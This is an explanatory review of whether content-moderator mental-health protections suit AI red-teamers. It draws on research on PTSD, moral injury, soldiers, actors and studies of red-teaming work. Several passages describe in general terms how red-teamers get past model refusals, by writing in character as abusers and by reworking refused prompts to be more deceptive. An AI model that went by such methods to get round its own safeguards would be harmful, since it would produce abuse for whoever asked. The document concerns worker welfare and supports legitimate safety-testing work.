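# Do protections for content moderators work for AI red-teamers who write harmful prompts?

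## What moderators and red-teamers do, and the harms at issue

Content moderators review what people post online and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules. AI red-teamers try to make an AI model, such as a chatbot, produce harmful output so that the developer can fix weaknesses before the public finds them. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), Spence and Bifulco cite a 2014 estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide and think the number has grown since. Red-teaming of generative AI became a normal step in releasing a model only after the launch of ChatGPT, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024).

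Content moderators and AI red-teamers both face abuse, violence and hatred for hours at a time. Employers already have protections for moderators, but extending them to red-teamers makes sense only if they have worked for moderators and also address what harms red-teamers. They may not address those harms, because red-teamers often write the harmful material themselves instead of reviewing what other people made, as moderators do.

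### The moderator's task

Moderators review comments, photographs, recordings and videos that users have reported or automated systems have flagged. They compare each item with the platform's written policy and decide whether to leave it up, remove it or refer it to someone else, in some cases the authorities. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, report that a decision takes roughly 10 to 30 seconds, and a moderator may make thousands of them in a shift.

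Companies audit moderators' decisions as well as measuring their speed. *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* (Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo) reports that a moderator has to agree with the manager or other assessor 95 per cent of the time, under policies that change often and sometimes without notice. Some moderators judge posts in a language that is not their first. Many never learn what happened after they passed a case to the authorities.

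Much of a moderator's queue is spam and other dull material. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. On average, they worked about 33 hours a week and spent three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material. Two thirds of them handled images or accounts of child physical or sexual abuse.

### The red-teamer's task

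A red-teamer usually starts with a harm to look for, such as hate speech or the sexual exploitation of children, rather than a queue of content to review. The red-teamer may first have to learn how the people who cause that harm talk. One red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of content moderators, data labelers and red-teamers, read white supremacist blogs to absorb the language and then brought it back to the team.

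The red-teamer then writes prompts. They may write as a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist, or as an ordinary user for whom a bad answer would be dangerous, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice (an example from Gillespie and colleagues). The red-teamer reads each reply and writes again until the model produces the harmful output or the red-teamer gives up. Then they grade the output, document it and start over. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this cycle "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*.

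Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, describe a red-teaming session in unusual detail. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who are commonly stereotyped as second-rate, to spend 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that stereotype. The chatbot was on the left side of the screen and a record sheet was on the right. For each attempt, participants rated how clearly the output broke the rule, or marked it as too ambiguous to judge. They also named the stereotype, explained their rating, saved the whole conversation and marked the passages that decided their rating.

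The group made 82 attempts, about four each. An attempt took 6.7 turns of conversation on average, and the longest took 26. That works out to about eleven minutes per attempt, compared with half a minute for a moderator's item. The study participants were newcomers, and professionals may well be quicker, but red-teamers still handle far fewer items than moderators, spend much longer on each, and reread their own words afterwards to annotate them.

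Total hours may also differ. The nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey reported a median of 15 hours a week with content, and an hour and a half at a stretch. Three fifths of all 67 workers in the survey reported 30 to 40 hours a week. The sample of red-teamers is very small, and four of the nine also moderated content and labelled data, so researchers couldn't attribute a symptom in any of those four to a single job. Some red-teamers also don't write prompts but run them from a prepared list and read the responses, which makes their work closer to moderation.

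### The conditions

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. It can follow exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. People who have it relive the event in intrusive memories or flashbacks, avoid reminders of it, think and feel more negatively than before, and stay on alert.

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires a qualifying exposure as well as symptoms. The American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognises four kinds of exposure: living through the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a relative or close friend, and repeated or extreme exposure to its aversive details. The fourth covers, for example, police officers who repeatedly go through the details of child abuse. It excludes anything seen through electronic media, television, films or pictures, unless the exposure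 is part of the person's work. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) lists the same exception in the revised edition. A moderator can therefore meet the exposure criterion through material seen on a screen at work. In a second study, Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. All 19 moderators reported work material that could qualify, but only one person in the other group did.

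The PTSD criterion is harder to apply to red-teamers. It refers to the details of a traumatic event, which suggests something that happened to somebody. A video of a real assault that a moderator watches fits, but an assault that a chatbot invented on request may not. The real accounts that a red-teamer reads in preparation might. Stereotypes and much hate speech can be wounding, but they involve no death, injury or sexual violence and would probably not qualify on their own. A red-teamer could therefore become ill through the work and still not meet the criteria for PTSD, so a low rate of PTSD among red-teamers would be weak evidence that the job is safe.

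The remaining terms describe patterns researchers see in people who work with the suffering of others. Secondary traumatic stress looks much like PTSD, with intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, but comes from other people's trauma. Vicarious trauma adds a lasting change in how a person sees themselves and the world. Burnout is emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a shrinking sense of accomplishment. Compassion fatigue is weariness from constantly empathizing, and many writers treat it as burnout and secondary traumatic stress combined. Spence and colleagues note that people use the terms somewhat interchangeably, but that secondary traumatic stress can follow a single exposure, whereas the other three build up over time.

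An intrusive memory is an unwanted memory of distressing material that comes to mind unprompted or at some reminder. Some of the 11 moderators whom Spence and Bifulco interviewed had images of child abuse come back to them during sex with their partners. Gauging the harm means measuring how distressing such memories are as well as counting them. In Gauthier and colleagues' second study, moderators and the comparison group reported similar numbers of work-related intrusions over two weeks, but moderators rated the distress from their worst one at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the comparison group.

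Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. It differs from the other harms because the sufferer may be the one who acted. A moderator might develop it from watching abuse they cannot stop. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the red-teamer's risk to the deliberate transgression the job requires, such as thinking like a harasser.

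### The protections, and what would show that they work

Exposure limits cap the time a worker spends with harmful material or the amount they handle. Softening tools blur images, remove colour or mute sound, and some workers try to get a similar effect by imagining a shield between themselves and the screen. Rotation moves people between kinds of material or tasks on a schedule. Wellbeing services offer counselling or similar professional support at the employer's expense. Peer support means discussing the work with colleagues who also do it. Resilience training, given before symptoms appear, teaches groups of workers to cope with stress. De-roling, which comes from acting, is a routine for leaving a role and returning to one's own identity.

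Spence and colleagues describe the support moderators get as mostly ad hoc, with little or no formal evaluation. Where researchers have studied a protection, the strength of the evidence depends on the study's design.

Most research on moderators consists of surveys, and a survey taken at one moment can show that two things are correlated but not whether one caused the other. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, an anonymous online survey completed by 167 moderators, those who drank more than before they took the job also reported more distress. Drinking may have worsened their distress, distress may have led them to drink, or a bad employer may have caused both. The survey also recruited people through personal networks and social media, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco avoided much of this problem by surveying a single company,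 where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. Their results are a better guide to how that workforce feels, but they still don't show what caused the distress, and they exclude moderators who had already quit.

A before-and-after comparison measures the same people twice, so differences between people cannot explain the result. Kim and colleagues measured participants before and after their 45-minute task. This design shows that something changed but not what caused the change, because no second group spent 45 minutes asking a chatbot harmless questions. Participants had also read a warning about offensive content, which could have affected their answers. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead when they test a protection, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many of them would have felt better a month later anyway.

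A randomised experiment assigns the protection at random, so the two groups differ at the outset only by luck. If the study is large enough, a later gap between them is the effect of the protection. But these experiments are often short and use volunteers and mild material, so they may measure mood after an hour when the question is about health after a year.

Saying that a protection "reduced trauma" means that workers have fewer symptoms than they would have had without it, so testing the claim requires a comparison group. If moderators' average distress score falls from 16 to 12 during resilience training, and untrained colleagues' average falls from 16 to 13 over the same weeks, the training accounts for one point of the four. Training can also help when nobody improves, as when trained workers stay at 16 while untrained ones climb to 20. A comparison group that wasn't randomly assigned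 is better than none. Gauthier and colleagues' two groups were alike in age, income and working hours, but people had chosen their own jobs, and those who take up moderation may differ from those who don't in ways that the questionnaires didn't measure.

### The questionnaires

Five instruments matter most for what follows.

| Instrument | Format | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Professional Quality of Life scale (ProQOL) | 30 items, each from 1 to 5 | Compassion satisfaction (the good side of helping), burnout and compassion fatigue, on separate subscales |
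| CORE-10 | 10 items, each from 0 to 4 | General distress over the past week, including anxiety, depression, trauma and risk to self |
| Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale | 17 items, each from 1 to 5 | Thoughts, emotions and intrusions that go with secondary and vicarious trauma |
| Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) | 20 items, each from 1 to 5 | Positive and negative emotions, as two scores |
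| Subjective Units of Distress Scale | One number from 0 to 100 | Distress at this moment |

ProQOL fits neither job well. *Professional Quality of Life Scale* (Stamm, 2009) addresses a "helper" who has direct contact with people's lives. A moderator never meets the child in the video, and a red-teamer's output may depict nobody. The three subscales also do not combine into an overall score. ProQOL's *Professional Quality of Life Measure* explains that the developers tried for years to create one but failed because they do not yet fully understand how the three relate.

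CORE-10 is broader, and CORC, a British organisation that publishes guidance on such measures, treats a score of 11 or more out of 40 as clinically significant. A high score can come from debt or divorce as easily as from work. The Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale, which its developers wrote for a survey of moderators, looks more specific, but a good part of what it measures may be general distress. When Spence and DeMarco gave both measures to the same people, the scores correlated at 0.77.

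PANAS and the 0 to 100 rating suit a single session, which is how Kim and colleagues used them. A jump on either shows that people felt worse at the end of the task, but not whether they still felt worse the next morning.

Even a questionnaire about PTSD itself can give misleading results. Of the 19 American moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study, five (26.3 per cent) scored above the cut-off on a self-report form, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one (5.3 per cent). A score above the cut-off is a reason to assess someone more closely, and a study that counts such scores as cases will overstate how common PTSD is.

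None of the five instruments has a scale for moral injury. PANAS includes "guilty" and "ashamed" among its negative emotions but combines them with fear and irritability in one total, so a red-teamer who ends a session ashamed of what they wrote can get the same score as one who ends it frightened by what they read.

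## How writing harmful prompts could harm the writer

Red-teamers could suffer harm from reading the model's output, from having written the prompt themselves, or from taking on a character to write it. These harms would cause different symptoms, and a protection against one may do nothing about the others.

Red-teamers and moderators both risk harm from exposure to disturbing content. If the model's output causes the harm, red-teamers should have intrusive memories of that output, and their symptoms should increase with its amount and vividness. A colleague who only read the transcript should fare as badly as the person who wrote the prompts. Prompts that the model refuses should do no harm, because they produce no disturbing output.

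Writing harmful prompts can be expected to cause guilt, shame and doubts about what sort of person could think of such things. These feelings probably depend more on what the red-teamer wrote than on how the model responded, so a prompt could distress its writer even if the model refused it. A colleague who read the same transcript would probably not be harmed in this way. Blurring the output would not help much, since the writer already knows what they asked for.

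Writing in character could harm red-teamers even if they feel no guilt. For example, someone who spends a week writing as a user with an eating disorder might begin to think about food as the character does. The effect would probably grow with the time spent in character, and perhaps with how much the character resembles the writer.

To separate these routes, researchers could pair each writer with a reader who sees the same transcript at the same pace. Any extra symptoms in the writers would then come from authorship or from the role. Having some writers work in character and others in their own voice would show what the role adds. Without such an experiment, the case for harm from authorship and role-taking depends heavily on analogies with other kinds of work.

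### The argument that red-teaming is a distinct hazard

Pendse and colleagues base their idea of "interactional labor" on the difference between watching harm and taking part in it. People who take part in harm in other jobs, such as soldiers who kill and slaughterhouse workers, report more symptoms. Pendse and colleagues favour shame as the explanation. Besides moral injury, they draw on the psychologist Higgins's proposal that people suffer when they see a gap between who they are and who they want or ought to be.

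Writing harmful prompts may distress red-teamers even though they know they are hurting nobody. As evidence, Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became stressed while giving electric shocks to a virtual woman. They conclude that employers owe red-teamers a higher standard of mental health support, and they draw on four professions that resemble parts of the job: actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators. The comparison with actors is the most relevant to writing in character, because the other three professions mostly deal with harm that other people have done.

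Gillespie and colleagues put more weight on what counts as success. They quote a red-teamer's proposed motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Red-teamers do well by producing the kind of abuse that moderators remove, so they could see their skill as evidence of bad character. Gillespie and colleagues predict guilt and a poor self-image in people who can't separate their identity from their transgressions. They also compare the risk to the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police. That comparison is a stretch, because a red-teamer can close the chat window, while an undercover officer has to stay in role in front of real criminals. The essay isn't based on a study of its own, so it gives reasons to look for these harms but little evidence that they occur.

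### People who kill as part of their job

Research on soldiers offers the best evidence that doing harm can be worse than seeing it. *Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress in Combat Veterans* (MacNair, 2002) used a large mid-1980s US government survey of Vietnam veterans. Of the combat veterans, 639 said they had killed someone or thought they had, and 963 said they had not. On a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms, the first group averaged 93.4 and the second 71.9, a gap of nearly one standard deviation.

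Heavier combat doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between veterans who had killed and those who hadn't. Those who had killed in light combat averaged 85.5, compared with 80.3 for those who had been in heavy combat without killing. MacNair also found no signs that those who had killed exaggerated their symptoms, at least among the 294 veterans tested for this.

A narrower comparison is closer to the difference between writing and viewing. MacNair compared veterans who had been present when civilians or prisoners were harmed. The 270 who said they were directly involved averaged 105.6, and the 154 who only saw it, and had never killed anyone, averaged 79.4. Both groups had witnessed harm, so exposure alone does not easily explain the difference. But the veterans who took part may have witnessed more such events, and some of them had probably killed in ordinary combat too. Both groups were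 also recalling events from a decade or more earlier. Some soldiers may also have had PTSD first and been more likely to kill because of it, since PTSD can cause outbursts of rage.

Following soldiers over time avoids some of these problems. *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* (Khan, Campbell-Sills and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 4,645 US soldiers before they went to Afghanistan and three times after they came back. The analysis adjusted for earlier psychiatric disorders and other combat stress. Eight to nine months after their return, soldiers who reported responsibility for a death had 1.42 times the odds of PTSD (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.86). At two to three months the ratio was 1.23, and the interval of 0.93 to 1.63 was compatible with no difference. The two intervals overlap so much that the apparent delay may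 be due to chance. If the delay is real and something similar happens in red-teamers, a questionnaire at the end of a session would miss the effect.

It is much less clear how much killing matters compared with witnessing. Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms*, analysed screening records from 2,797 soldiers back from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom reported killing or causing a death. Killing predicted PTSD symptoms even after the researchers controlled for being injured, seeing bodies and watching someone die. But its standardised coefficient, which puts predictors on a common scale, was only 0.07, against 0.26 for those other experiences combined. An earlier study of Vietnam veterans suggested that killing mattered more than other combat experiences. In a news release about that study, UCSF (2009) quoted the lead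 researcher, Shira Maguen, as surprised at how far "the effects of being in combat faded in comparison" with killing.

*The Roles of Combat Exposure, Personal Vulnerability, and Involvement in Harm* also gives reason to doubt that taking part in harm is the main cause of PTSD. It examined 260 men from the same Vietnam survey who had been assessed for PTSD more rigorously than by a questionnaire score. Only combat exposure proved necessary for the disorder. Harming civilians or prisoners may still have added to the risk, but men could develop PTSD without having done so.

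The effects of perpetration may also show up more in other problems than in PTSD. In the Iraq sample, killing was closer to the other combat experiences as a predictor of anger (0.10 against 0.12) and alcohol abuse (0.07 against 0.10) than as a predictor of PTSD, and it predicted relationship problems when they did not. Neither Maguen and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues found a link between killing and depression after their adjustments. If writing harmful prompts has similar effects, a survey of red-teamers that covered only PTSD and low mood could miss much of the harm.

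Guilt is the part of this research most likely to apply to writing harmful prompts, but even veterans' guilt is not only about what they did. Esquillo, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Action-guilt, survivor-guilt, and depression in combat-related PTSD*, studied 61 veterans with PTSD. Guilt about their own actions and guilt about having survived each predicted how severe their symptoms were. Because all the veterans already had PTSD, the study can't show that guilt causes it.

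Soldiers also face danger, which could account for some of their symptoms. MacNair therefore suggested studying people whose jobs require them to do harm but don't put them in danger. Slaughterhouse workers come closer to that, although their work is still dangerous. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021) cites an average of two amputations a week in the United States. The paper reviewed 14 studies and found higher rates of depression and anxiety among slaughterhouse workers, many of whom are poor and work long shifts in cold, damp and noisy buildings. A Danish study in the review tried to allow for the job's low status by comparing slaughterhouse workers with janitors and home-care workers, and the slaughterhouse workers still had lower wellbeing.

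Comparing jobs inside the slaughterhouse is a better test of whether killing itself causes harm, but the results conflict. In a survey of 137 unionised American workers, those on the kill floor were more distressed than those who cut up the carcasses. Among 951 workers in Brazil, however, those in cutting jobs had much higher rates of problems such as anxiety and depression. Interviews with 13 South African slaughterers do suggest that killing can cause lasting distress. The men described the trauma of a first kill, and recurring dreams and nightmares.

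The main difference between these workers and red-teamers is that the workers' actions had real victims. A soldier can feel guilty about a particular person's death, and a slaughterer has killed an animal. A red-teamer who makes a chatbot threaten an imaginary woman can truthfully say that nobody got hurt. They might still feel guilty if they based the prompt on a real person, or if someone later used their technique to do harm, but this is inference. The studies of killing make it plausible that people judge themselves by what they have done as well as by what they have seen, but they don't estimate how much distress remains when the victim is imaginary.

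### Harming someone who isn't real

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three saw and heard her. She grew more uncomfortable with each shock, shouted that she wanted to stop and finally slumped forward. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start and then received her answers only as text.

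Many of those who could see her behaved as if she might be suffering. Six of the 23 stopped before giving all 20 shocks, and 12 said they had wanted to stop. When she failed to answer a question near the end, they waited a median of 23 seconds before marking her wrong, and eight repeated the question. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end of the test. In interviews afterwards, some said they had felt bad directly, and others said they had felt bad because they imagined it was real.

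In the text-only group, which is closer to most work with a chatbot, nobody stopped and only one person had wanted to. These participants waited a median of 7 seconds at the same question. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose around the shocks, and their heart rate went up when the test began. But by the end their heart rate had fallen from 82 to about 79 beats per minute, close to where it started, and they reported no significant increase in sensations such as trembling and sweating. Pendse and colleagues cite this group as showing significant stress responses to a learner who existed only as text. That reading is generous because starting a test and hearing a loud buzz at each shock could raise arousal without any concern for a victim.

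The study by Slater and colleagues also doesn't show that text is harmless. The woman in the text-only condition never protested, so the two groups differed in what she communicated as well as in how she appeared. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if she had objected in writing. A red-teamer who gets a model to play a victim begging them to stop would be in roughly that untested situation.

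The experiment also gives little evidence of how long such distress lasts. Pendse and colleagues write of "extended states of distress", but the shocks took about ten minutes, and the virtual woman reappeared before the participants left to tell them she was fine. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, mentions a critic who thought the experience could traumatise people. Slater and colleagues designed the study so that any distress would pass quickly, and they checked participants for ill effects before they left. Their results don't show that anyone still felt guilty afterwards.

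Past learning might make an act feel bad even when it has no victim. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes a kind of learning in which people attach a negative value to an action that has led to bad outcomes before. The feeling can persist even when they know the action is harmless this time, as when an actor fires a fake gun at a colleague. Writing a threat or a slur might trigger the same aversion, even if no person receives it. But brief discomfort while typing is very different from the lasting guilt that defines moral injury.

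### Playing a character

Actors also act out harm without hurting anyone, and some have had trouble leaving a role behind. Pendse and colleagues cite Seton, who coined the term "postdramatic stress", on actors who played patients with depression and cancer for medical trainees. Some began to have the symptoms they had been performing. This is the clearest example of a role itself causing harm, because a sick patient has done nothing wrong and guilt is therefore an unlikely explanation. Other reports describe actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook their characters' thoughts for their own. These cases suggest that a role can still affect someone after the performance ends, but they do not show how often this happens or whether the same actors would have had problems anyway.

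Actors perform a part with body and voice and may repeat it for months, while red-teamers type and may go through several characters in a day, so on those grounds the effect should be weaker in red-teamers. But red-teamers have to invent what a character would say, which could mean thinking further into the character's motives than actors do, since actors usually receive a script. No study of actors settles which of these differences matters more.

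People's outlooks can also change without role-play. Pendse and colleagues note that some content moderators have adopted fringe views after repeatedly seeing them at work. If a red-teamer who writes as a white supremacist starts to find the arguments more convincing, the cause may be reading the arguments rather than playing the role.

In *Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Theatrical Representations of Aggressive Behavior*, Berceanu, Matu and Macavei (2020) randomly assigned 40 Romanian acting students to perform or watch a ten-minute scene in which two office workers go from bullying to stabbing with a pencil and throwing hot coffee. Ten of the performers acted out the violence, while the other ten sat facing each other across a table and recounted the same events in monologues. Depressed mood rose more in the students who acted out the scene than in those who recounted it.

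This is mildly reassuring for red-teamers. Typing as an attacker is more like recounting violence across a table than performing it, so it may affect mood less. The experiment also found no significant difference in depressed mood between performers and spectators overall, so it does not support the idea that taking part is worse than watching. But with ten people in each condition, it could easily have missed a difference. The researchers took their measurements within minutes of the performance, and they note that physical contact between the actors may have affected the result.

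### Reasons writing may do less harm than viewing

The analogies make it plausible that writing harmful prompts causes guilt and some blurring of identity, but they don't show that red-teamers are worse off than moderators. A writer may be better protected than a viewer in several ways.

Red-teamers have more control than moderators over what they see. A moderator opens the next item without knowing whether it will be spam or a murder. A red-teamer chooses the subject and writes the request, can often pause before sending it, and knows roughly what may come back. This should reduce the shock of exposure, although a model can still return something more graphic than the writer had in mind. Control helps less with guilt, because a red-teamer who picked every word of the prompt can't say, as a moderator can, that somebody else put the material in front of them.

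Expecting the material does not make it easier to forget. People tend to remember words they produced themselves better than words they read, which psychologists call the generation effect. The usual experiments test deliberate recall of ordinary words, so they don't show that a red-teamer's prompts will return as intrusive memories. But they are a reason to ask about memories of the prompt as well as of the output.

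Distance from the victim may also reduce distress. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, asked students to kill ladybirds with a machine that only made a noise. Some sat beside the machine, and others operated it from another room while watching and listening by video. Among the 205 who believed the insects were dying, those in the other room reported less negative emotion (5.1 compared with 5.9 on a nine-point scale), though they still disliked the task. A red-teamer who reads text about an invented victim is even more distant, so their discomfort may be weaker. However, an insect is a poor stand-in for a person, and the study measured only how people felt just after the task. Distance offers less protection when the model produces realistic images, video or speech.

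When a model refuses a prompt, the red-teamer has no harmful output to read, while a moderator has to look at whatever arrives. But a refusal rarely ends the job. The red-teamer rewrites the prompt, often making it more deceptive or detailed, so a well-defended model could reduce red-teamers' exposure to harmful output while increasing how much harmful material they have to write. If writing this material harms them, safer models might make that part of the work worse.

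Writing harmful prompts repeatedly could make the work easier or become a problem. Berceanu and colleagues noticed that actors who reacted with disgust at the first readings often found the most violent moments funny after several rehearsals. Performers also reported more positive feelings about the violence than spectators did. The researchers link this to a theory that repeated aggression can become enjoyable, but the laughter may just as well be a way of coping. Red-teamers who stop minding the work may have adapted to it, or they may start to worry about why it no longer bothers them.

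The purpose of the work may be the best protection against guilt. Red-teamers write abuse so that a developer can prevent it, and research on soldiers suggests that justification matters. When MacNair removed veterans who reported killing civilians or prisoners, the average score of those who had killed fell from 93.4 to 86.5, still well above the 71.9 of veterans who had not killed. *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* similarly reports that other studies consistently link killing a noncombatant to worse health, but that their findings on killing enemy combatants are mixed, with one finding a lower risk of PTSD.

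A good reason may therefore reduce guilt without removing it, and only while the person believes in it. Red-teamers may struggle to keep believing in it if they never learn what happened to their reports. Gillespie and colleagues write that it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find ever get fixed.

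## What has been measured in red-teamers

Researchers know much less about red-teamers' health than about moderators'. Gauthier and colleagues compared moderators' symptoms of PTSD, depression, physical illness and substance use with established clinical cut-offs. Studies of red-teamers have mostly relied on interviews, mood questionnaires, and single questions about sleep or nightmares. These studies give some idea of what distresses red-teamers, but not of how common PTSD and moral injury are among them.

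### Symptoms in people who do the job

The main survey to include professional red-teamers is AURA, in which Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, but only one of those seven worked solely as a red-teamer. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, referrals, technology companies and the contractors that supply those companies with workers. They acknowledge that the sample may favour people who stayed in the work, so it could miss those who became ill and left.

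Survey respondents rated their sleep from 1 to 5, and how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts from 1 to 7. Sleep averaged 3.46, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56. Both averages cover all 67 workers, 58 of whom did no red-teaming.

The combined average of 2.56 on the nightmare question is almost useless for judging how the red-teamers were doing. It would be the same if the nine red-teamers had averaged 6 and everyone else about 2, or if the red-teamers had averaged 1 and everyone else 2.8. The question also covered only frequency, but among moderators the distress caused by intrusive memories stood out more than their number.

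The results on working hours are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write that people who spent more time with harmful content slept worse. But the correlations they print are positive (0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for hours at a stretch), and a higher score on their scale appears to mean better sleep. Unless they reversed the scale for this calculation, the correlations mean that people with longer hours slept better. Even if the written description is right, the correlation comes mostly from moderators and data labellers, who worked much longer hours than the red-teamers.

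Red-teamers worked shorter hours, but their material was no milder. Eight of the nine had worked with hate speech, eight with self-harm and eight with misinformation, compared with 78, 78 and 52 per cent of the whole sample. One interviewee described having to generate, test and sift through "the worst of the worst of the Internet". Another didn't feel affected enough to use the support services offered. Only five of the nine surveyed had used professional support.

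Some of what troubled the interviewed red-teamers had little to do with harmful material. One said their team was always overbooked because the company was releasing so many features. Another expected the volume of work to rise sharply, didn't know how the team would keep up, and said all their colleagues were nervous about it. A third complained that people notice red-teaming only when something goes wrong.

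Conflict with colleagues can add to the strain, according to *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a study based on interviews with 17 people in China. Most were red-teamers at companies or researchers at universities, and more than half had under a year's experience. Companies often brought in red-teamers just before a product's release, when any serious flaw they found could delay it. The "blue team", the people responsible for defending the system, usually outnumbered the red-teamers. One red-teamer said his boss had hinted they should let the blue team win. Another said leaders were furious when his team found a way into a weather-prediction system and the defenders couldn't block it.

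A general distress questionnaire can't separate this kind of pressure from the effects of harmful content. An employer that saw high scores might respond by blurring images or shortening sessions, even if the main problem was that managers didn't want to hear what the red-teamers had found.

The interviews also include accounts of harm from the content itself, but these mostly concern labelling and viewing. One participant found repetitive labelling as exhausting as taking part in psychological experiments for an hour or two. A female red-teamer recalled a male colleague, who had since resigned, saying that looking at AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. Managers gradually moved that work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. The colleague's story is second-hand, but it resembles moderators' reports of images of child abuse coming back to them during sex. If it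 is accurate, AI-generated images can have similar effects to real ones, including on people who did not write the prompts.

Ren and colleagues conclude that red-teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than testing ordinary software. This is plausible, since few software testers have to label violent or pornographic images. But the study had no comparison group of software testers and used no symptom scale, so it can't show how much greater the risk is or how many red-teamers become ill.

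### An early survey with cheerful results

The most reassuring findings come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before ChatGPT's release, it paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack its early language models, and they made 38,961 attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that these workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The paper bases this on "surveys and informal feedback" and gives no figures for the people who wrote the attacks.

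It does give figures for a separate group of 15 people who read and graded conversations others had written. In 49 questionnaires, they rated how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average rating was 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, 0.31 for upset, and 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid.

A few people could still have been unhappy despite these averages. An average of 0.24 for "ashamed" could come from twelve questionnaires with a 1 and 37 with a 0, or from three with a 4 and 46 with a 0. The questionnaire was optional, and the company paying the workers sent it through a shared chat channel. People who liked the work may have been more willing to reply, and those who stayed longer had more chances to reply.

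The crowdworkers who wrote the attacks also had freedoms that an employee may lack. They chose their own topics, and the instructions told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Anyone who found the work upsetting could stop after a single set of five conversations. Many did little, since about 50 people produced 80 per cent of the attacks. Some also reused a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for some group, which takes much less imagination than writing as an abuser. Their enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to how an employee would feel after months of writing assigned prompts about child abuse.

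At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues were more worried about reviewers than writers, because reviewers would see harmful conversations they hadn't helped to write. They let reviewers preview and skip conversations, and kept in daily contact with them. Their concern fits the argument that writers are better protected because they know what is coming, but it conflicts with Pendse and colleagues' view that taking part in harmful exchanges creates mental health risks of its own. Anthropic had no comparable figures for writers, so its survey can't settle the disagreement.

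### Guilt and moral injury

Most of the evidence that red-teamers feel guilty about what they write comes from interviews. Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Gillespie and colleagues predicted this pattern, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the seven red-teamers described it. Their main example is the interviewee who studied white supremacist blogs. That experience sounds unpleasant, but the interviewee doesn't clearly describe guilt.

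Two survey respondents felt guilt and had intrusive thoughts about their work outside working hours, and often went back over their decisions. The study doesn't link either respondent to red-teaming. A moderator could have the same thoughts after leaving up a post they should have removed.

Zhang and colleagues then held workshops in which 14 people voted on whether 11 problems identified in the survey and interviews matched their own experience. The six that drew the strongest agreement included psychological and physical symptoms from generating, analysing or researching harmful content. The three that drew the least were moral injury, mistaken expectations about the toll of the work, and the "double-edged sword of heroism".

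This result is weak evidence about moral injury in red-teamers, because only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. The others were mostly moderators, content designers and data annotators. If moral injury comes from writing harmful prompts, people who rarely or never write them would have little reason to vote for it. The vote does weaken the case for treating moral injury as a common problem across all content work.

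AURA is evidence that some people who red-teamed in 2023 found it morally troubling and thought less of themselves for being good at it. It didn't use a scale for moral injury or compare red-teamers' guilt with that of other workers. It also didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether the guilt lasted. Later research describes the evidence in stronger terms. Kim and colleagues, for example, introduce their study by saying that recent work has begun to document "moral injury among red-teamers".

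Zhang and colleagues are themselves more cautious in places. They refer to "subjective experiences of moral dissonance" and call for researchers to track moral injury and negative self-judgement in people who generate harmful content and compare them with people who only view it.

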